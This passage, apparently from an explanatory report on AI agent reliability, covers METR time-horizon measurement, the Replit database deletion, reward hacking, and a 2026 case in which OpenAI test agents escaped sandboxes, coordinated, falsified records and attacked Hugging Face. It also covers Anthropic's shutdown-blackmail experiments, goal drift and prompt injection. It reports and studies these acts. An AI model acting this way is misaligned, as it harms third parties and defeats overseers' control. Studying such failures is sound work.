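Agents repair many of their mistakes, but the formula counts any mistake as a failure of the whole task. When the hotel's website rejected the booking form in the conference example, the agent added the missing name and tried again. An agent that repairs half its mistakes before they do any damage has an effective failure rate of 0.5 per cent per step instead of 1 per cent, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 61 per cent.

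Checks between stages can help even more. Suppose the harness divides the 100 steps into ten stages, tests the result of each stage, and repeats any stage that fails the test. Each stage succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If the test catches nine out of ten failures, the whole run succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, with roughly a tenth more work. This works only if the harness can undo a failed stage.

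The formula also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Mistakes tend to cluster, because a false statement stays in the context and can lead to others. Clustering makes bad runs worse, but for the same total number of mistakes, it also leaves more runs with none. For example, 100 runs of 100 steps with an average error rate of 1 per cent contain about 100 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, about 37 runs have none. If they come in groups of five within the same run, about 82 runs have none. The average error rate per step therefore can't predict how many runs will succeed on its own, so researchers have to test agents on whole tasks.

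### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The version described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

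1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task. Software scores the results, and people review any runs that look like reward hacking.
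3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time people need.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human working time, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2. The 80 per cent horizon is the point at which the same curve passes 80 per cent.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they succeed at. A set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The people METR times have no prior knowledge of the project, so their speed is closer to that of a new employee than to that of someone who knows the code.

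### Estimates in 2026

The first four estimates below come from METR's January report. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
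| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | METR considers the range above 16 hours unreliable |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, so its current figures for the older models may differ slightly.

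METR tested the early Mythos model in March 2026 and published the result in May. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR calls measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" because it has too few tasks of that length. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When an agent completes nearly every task, there are also too few failures to show where its success starts to drop.

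METR's time-horizon estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. When it updated its test suite in January, its estimate rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4, although the models were the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

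The growth rate is more certain, since ErnestScribbler's changes moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. In METR's January data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every three months from 2024 onward.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results that include much longer tasks. A news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the main source of uncertainty remains.

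### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. Its success then falls as radioactive material decays, halving with every additional period of length h:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

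The half-life model is the pⁿ formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 50 per cent of tasks that take a person one hour, 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks.

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Setting P(success) to 0.8 gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

so an agent's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The GPT-5 and o3 figures below were collected by the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. They come from METR's older test suite, which is why they differ from those in the previous table. The 80 per cent figure for Mythos comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), a less reliable source that repeats a social media post.

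| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.23 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 960 minutes | 186 minutes | At most 0.19 |

All four ratios are well below 0.32. With a constant failure rate, GPT-5 should complete 80 per cent of 44-minute tasks, but METR's curve puts the figure at about 72 per cent. The agents succeed less often on short tasks, and more often on long ones, than Ord's model predicts from their 50 per cent horizons. The test is limited because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratios partly reflect the shape of curve it chose.

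Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the resulting success rates, in per cent, for an agent or person with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours.

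| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93 | 84 | 74 |
| 10 hours | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 hours | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| 40 hours | 6 | 20 | 31 |

The data compare short tasks with long ones and don't record when in a run the agent failed. They therefore don't show that an agent becomes more reliable as a run goes on, as it might if it had understood the problem by then.

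Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It would succeed on 75 per cent of one-hour tasks, 47 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 44 per cent of 20-hour tasks. Its overall failure rate per hour would appear to fall as tasks got longer, even though the rate was constant for each kind of task. METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

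The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an AI has to fail at it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. If every minute carried the same risk, the 30-minute tasks would be much harder. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. The result also means that increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

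### Does reliability improve as fast as average success?

METR reports very similar trends for the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, and Hamilton found little change in k as models improved. On these tasks, then, the 80 per cent horizon has grown about as fast as the 50 per cent horizon but remains much shorter. If the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon stays near 0.2, a model that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about eight hours.

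Many uses need much higher reliability than 80 per cent. Someone who hands over a hundred bookings won't be satisfied if twenty go wrong. But nobody has a good estimate of the 99 per cent horizon. If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours, its 99 per cent horizon would be about nine minutes with a constant failure rate, or about 30 seconds under Hamilton's formula with k = 0.6. Ord writes that Hamilton's formula gives a 99 per cent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data don't show which is right.

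METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result. If 2 per cent of the tasks were impossible because of an error in the test, even a perfect agent could not reach 99 per cent.

### Results on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check. Much real work has neither, and METR acknowledges that agents do worse on untidy tasks. Agents also score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain.

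OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks from its own researchers that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed on 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model.

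Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) had announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because an agent may complete a well-specified three-day task and still fail half the three-hour tasks that busy people describe in a sentence or two.

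Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

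On Epoch's research tasks, the models often relied on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Both habits make it harder for an agent to recover from a mistake, because it has to notice the mistake before it can correct it. METR's new tests showed a similar weakness in judgement. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests for its own research, and that none of the designs was good enough to use, though the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close.

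Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Faisal reports that Naam calculated an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes for internal tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes for those at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

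The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons estimated from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not with METR measurements of the same models. Some of the tasks researchers gave their agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of them were, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75 per cent of the time and would have no 80 per cent horizon. But the OpenAI and Epoch results both support Naam's general point that a long horizon on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how an agent will do on ordinary work.

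### Running a business for weeks

Running a business has no final answer to grade, and a small mistake can keep costing money for weeks. In 2025, an experiment called Project Vend by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves.

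The shop lost money, mostly through ordinary misjudgements. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic employees a discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

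Anthropic reported better results from a second phase in December 2025, when newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely ended the losses. One procedure required the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because the models and procedures changed together, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which researchers can repeat the same long run many times. In the original 2025 study, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson found that the best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, try to sell goods that hadn't arrived, and then spend the rest of the run on the imagined crisis. Agents rarely recovered. The collapses didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of context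 probably wasn't the main cause. Those models are old, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the runs clearly show how one mistake can lead to many others.

### Accidental damage

A success rate counts all failures equally. An agent that leaves a report unfinished and an agent that deletes the company's records both score zero, so a time horizon doesn't measure how much damage an agent does when it fails.

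In a well-known example from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, but he found that Replit's rollback function worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

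This separation protects the live data even if the agent makes the same mistake again. A more accurate model would be less likely to issue such a command, but even a rare mistake becomes probable over thousands of runs.

It is less clear whether the deletion was an honest error. An agent makes an honest error when it acts on a false belief, such as mistaking a live database for a test copy, or when it no longer has the relevant instruction. It breaks a rule deliberately when the rule is in its context, its reasoning or actions show that it has taken the rule into account, and it goes ahead anyway. Lemkin had repeated the instruction several times, which is evidence that the agent was not simply unaware of it. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but that is poor evidence of why it ran the command.

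The unapproved email deletions in Wang and colleagues' compaction experiment are easier to classify. In nearly every case, the summary had left out the instruction to wait, so the agent wasn't disobeying an instruction in its context. The researchers knew this because they had the full context from before and after the summary. Someone investigating a real incident needs the same record, including exactly what was in the context when the agent issued the destructive command.

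## When agents pursue a task by unauthorised means

An agent can also break a rule deliberately because that looks like the way to finish the task. The usual method of training agents can unintentionally encourage this.

### How training rewards shortcuts

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a simple case from about ten years earlier. A program playing a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

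An AI travel agent could learn to make up booking references. Suppose it trains on a simulated booking site, where a program gives it a point if its final file contains two references. The agent can earn the point by booking a train and a hotel for under 400 euros, or by inventing both references.

Reinforcement learning on whole runs makes the actions in high-scoring runs more probable, whatever those actions were. A simplified model shows how quickly a shortcut can spread. Take the odds of the shortcut, which are the probability that the agent uses it divided by the probability that it doesn't. If each round of training favours the approach with the higher average reward, then

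odds after n rounds = odds at the start × e^(ηn(r_S − r_H))

where r_S is the average reward for the shortcut, r_H is the average reward for honest booking, and η sets how strongly each round changes the model. Suppose that η is 1, the agent starts by using the shortcut in 1 per cent of runs, and the shortcut earns the point 90 per cent of the time.

| How often honest booking earns the point | Runs that use the shortcut after seven rounds |
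|---|---|
| 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 58% |
| Never | 85% |

Real training is less regular than this, but a shortcut is still likely to spread fastest on tasks that the agent can rarely complete honestly.

Training strengthens persistence in the same way, because an agent that gives up receives no reward. Hard tasks require persistence, but it also gives an agent more opportunities to find a shortcut. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing one, the chance of finding at least one is 2 per cent over 20 steps and 86 per cent over 2,000.

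OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives two examples from its own training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and again received a reward.

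The first agent clearly cheated. The second did what the instruction literally required, and its result might even have pleased a user. OpenAI points out that developers often want agents to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to decide during training which shortcuts to penalise.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

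To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its customers' agents have. During these tests, OpenAI didn't run its software that monitors models' written reasoning. Some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's commercial products allow.

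The agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's two accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents find ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this late in the month. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide that the run need not stop. |
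| 4 to 6 July | Agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests. |
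| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into an application run by another company's customer and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

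Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the earlier signs.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever found a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks were 22 per cent of the test, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

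(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Both findings fit the simple model of training, in which shortcuts have the greatest advantage when honest work rarely succeeds and runs are long. But the findings are correlations, and agents with hard tasks had more reason to ask for any help, including legitimate help.

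A task that was never solved may still be possible. The test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, which would be more than 198 tasks. Both figures can be right if models solved some of those tasks in another way. The agents had no approved way to get credit for reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI is now training models to identify broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop.

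### A mistaken belief about the grader

News reports in July described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the records of about 1,300 runs, including the models' written reasoning.

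They found that within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But the agents had read the public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained the answer. Most of their later work went into making their answers look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

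Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or systems the group could use | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
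| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the grader for about 60 of the agents and solutions for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI used its own version, which checked only whether the answer was correct, so the agents could have submitted their answers at the start and received full marks. Attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores. The incident is an unusual case of reward hacking because the agents had already found a shortcut that worked, and they caused most of the harm while trying to hide it.

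In at least 96 of the runs, the agent also falsified records to make one action look like another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automatic grader, and very rarely about deceiving people. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

### How the agents influenced one another

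About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active during the attack's main phase, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. The agents divided up the work. One that had concluded its own task was impossible handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and assigned work to many others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

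Some agents hesitated. OpenAI describes one that stopped after reasoning that the task didn't cover harming a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent was another copy of a model in the same test and had no authority to give the go-ahead.

Other agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and kept out of it. When a second agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a third objected that this would be manipulation, and the second dropped the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

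No agent in the records alerted a person, but the investigators found between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. A clear channel for reporting problems might have helped the second group, although none of them looked for one.

Reward hacking doesn't explain all of this. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. OpenAI thinks the co-operation grew out of training in which models learn to work in teams. In its training records, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the research model. Developers who train agents to co-operate therefore also have to teach them whose requests to accept.

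### Training or human error?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It also acknowledges that its safeguards and its response to early warnings were inadequate.

Several outside experts focus more on the people involved. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that describing an AI as acting on its own takes some of the blame off the company. Cools points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed their instructions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, similarly argues in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it."

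Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies in the same article that attacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. The later investigation supports him. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. The agents discussed this limit at length in their reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact wording, so outsiders can't judge how clear it was.

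The criticism of the test set-up is stronger. Stephen Casper, of Harvard, told Scientific American that OpenAI should already have been monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of judging each step separately. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, considers such tests normal but says OpenAI should probably have isolated this one completely. Jason Keirstead, of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents had more access than they needed to download software. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

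*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor who criticises OpenAI for assessing the risk only once, at the start of the test. An agent may gain new abilities during a long run, such as internet access, and Alabi argues that each change should prompt a fresh decision on whether the run may continue. OpenAI's staff had several chances to make that decision. On 27 June they knew that agents were communicating in an unapproved way, but they let the run continue.

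OpenAI's experiments suggest that the set-up strongly affected the models' behaviour. When OpenAI repeated the test with the harness and standing instructions that its customers' agents have, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It reached both results with hindsight and describes the first as preliminary in its technical report.

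The incident depended on failures in both the models' training and the set-up. Models that stopped when a task looked impossible would have done little harm in the same set-up, and a better sandbox would probably have greatly reduced the harm even with the models as they were. Improving the set-up is quicker, because a company can isolate a test or switch on a monitor within days, whereas retraining a model takes longer and its results are less certain.

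### What the incident can show about deployed agents

The incident shows that current models can work around technical controls for days without human direction, even when their instructions forbid it. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because few customers give an agent a hacking task that may be impossible, switch off its safeguards and let it run for days alongside thousands of copies.

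The 700 agents that joined the attack also can't be counted as 700 independent pieces of evidence, because most joined after reading messages from those already taking part. A single chance discovery may therefore have led to hundreds of decisions to join. If OpenAI had rerun the test, there might have been no attack, or a worse one.

There is still some reason for concern about deployed agents, because about 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. According to Fortune (2026), the same model tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently assess its abilities. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. The misbehaviour is therefore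 not isolated, but its rate is unknown because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Safeguards that make attacks much rarer may still leave some. Suppose one run in 1,000 would lead to an attack if there were no safeguards, and safeguards make attacks 100 times rarer. A company with a million runs a month would still have about ten attacks each month. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on how often users set tasks that agents can't complete.

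Wijk and colleagues studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, and the terms of their investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. There was so much material that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although some of the agents under investigation ran on that model. They found that its analysis contained errors and often reflected the point of view of the agents it described.

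### Blackmail in a fictional company

Unlike real incidents, experiments let researchers repeat a situation many times. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for an agent deliberately harming the organisation it works for. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

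Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs, and several other companies' models did so in most runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting and leave few other options, so the figures don't predict behaviour in a real office. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested.

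Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after changes to training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, with no blackmail. A developer could achieve that by training a model on the test's own scenarios, but the score would then show little about how the model behaves elsewhere. In the paper's experiments on older Claude models, training on situations close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

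Another method carried over better to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it gave good advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Although the model never faced the dilemma itself in this training, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. These methods probably work because a model that has learned why an action is wrong can apply that understanding to situations its developers didn't foresee.

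The perfect score covers only one kind of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer failures of leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These are case studies in experimental scenarios, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are. The Hugging Face agents also faced a different kind of pressure from the models in the blackmail test. An unfinished task was enough to lead them to use unauthorised means, without any threat to replace them.

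### Models that side with their grader

The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days reasoning about how to satisfy a grader. It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model generally works this way, because a good grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares this problem to that of a game-playing program that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the program learned to run right, and its designers couldn't distinguish this from seeking the coin until someone moved the coin.

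Højmark and colleagues devised a way to test whether language models seek reward. They trained a model further on invented documents to teach it that its grader rewarded one kind of behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. For example, the documents might state that the grader prefers short answers and users prefer long ones. The researchers then measured how often the model did what each party preferred. A model that changes its answers to suit the grader is seeking reward and not just trying to be useful.

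Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes applying the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Since the versions came from the same run, this is good evidence that the training itself increased the tendency. But the run trained only the model's abilities, with no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the result doesn't show how strongly current products favour their graders.

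Varied training could help this tendency spread, because a habit of working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in every environment. Suppose an agent trains for ten rounds, each on a different booking site. A trick that works on only one site can earn reward once, but the habit can earn it in all ten rounds. If every round used the same site, the trick could earn reward every time too.

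This would be awkward for developers, who vary training so that models learn general skills instead of tricks. They still have a reason to vary it, because varied training also favours honest skills that work everywhere. But they should check what the grader in each environment rewards, since a model can develop a general habit of exploiting graders from many small faults in them.

### Goals that change during a run

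In reward hacking, the agent still pursues a high score but uses the wrong means. An agent's goal can also change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They warn that the shift can be gradual and cause only subtle changes in behaviour, which makes it hard to detect in an agent that runs for a long time without supervision.

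To measure it, they gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals during the task. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support from its harness, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift increased along with the models' tendency to repeat patterns already in the context, which suggests that an agent's earlier actions can come to influence it more than its instructions do. For example, an AI travel agent that has spent 200 steps comparing luxury hotels may keep doing so even though the user asked for something cheap.

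These models are several generations old, so the amount they drifted is weak evidence of how much current agents drift. The Hugging Face incident is a recent example with a different cause. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original task, but carried on. A harness can counter forgetting by repeating the user's goal in every call, but that wouldn't have been enough for this agent, because it still knew what its task was.

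## Attacks on agents, misuse and legal responsibility

An agent can also do harm by following an outsider's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model. An email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent also forwards the messages.

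### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's goal and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user than the page, but does not guarantee that it will.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Someone could type a database command into the name field of a form, and the software would run it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database treats anything in the name field as a name. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models don't inherently separate instructions from data. An official explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that a model only predicts the next token, so developers may never be able to rule out these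 attacks completely. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

The NCSC compares an agent to a "confusable deputy", a system that someone without authority can trick into using its authority for them. For example, a thief with no right to charge a user's payment card could trick an AI travel agent that has that right into charging it.

### Why acting and duration matter

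Suppose someone plants a false account number for deposits on a hotel's web page. A chatbot may copy the number into an itinerary, where the user can question it, but an agent may pay the deposit to that account. Qi and colleagues cite a real case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

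A long run gives attackers more opportunities, and small risks add up just as an agent's own errors do. If each item an agent reads has an independent probability q of misleading it, the chance that at least one of n items misleads it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

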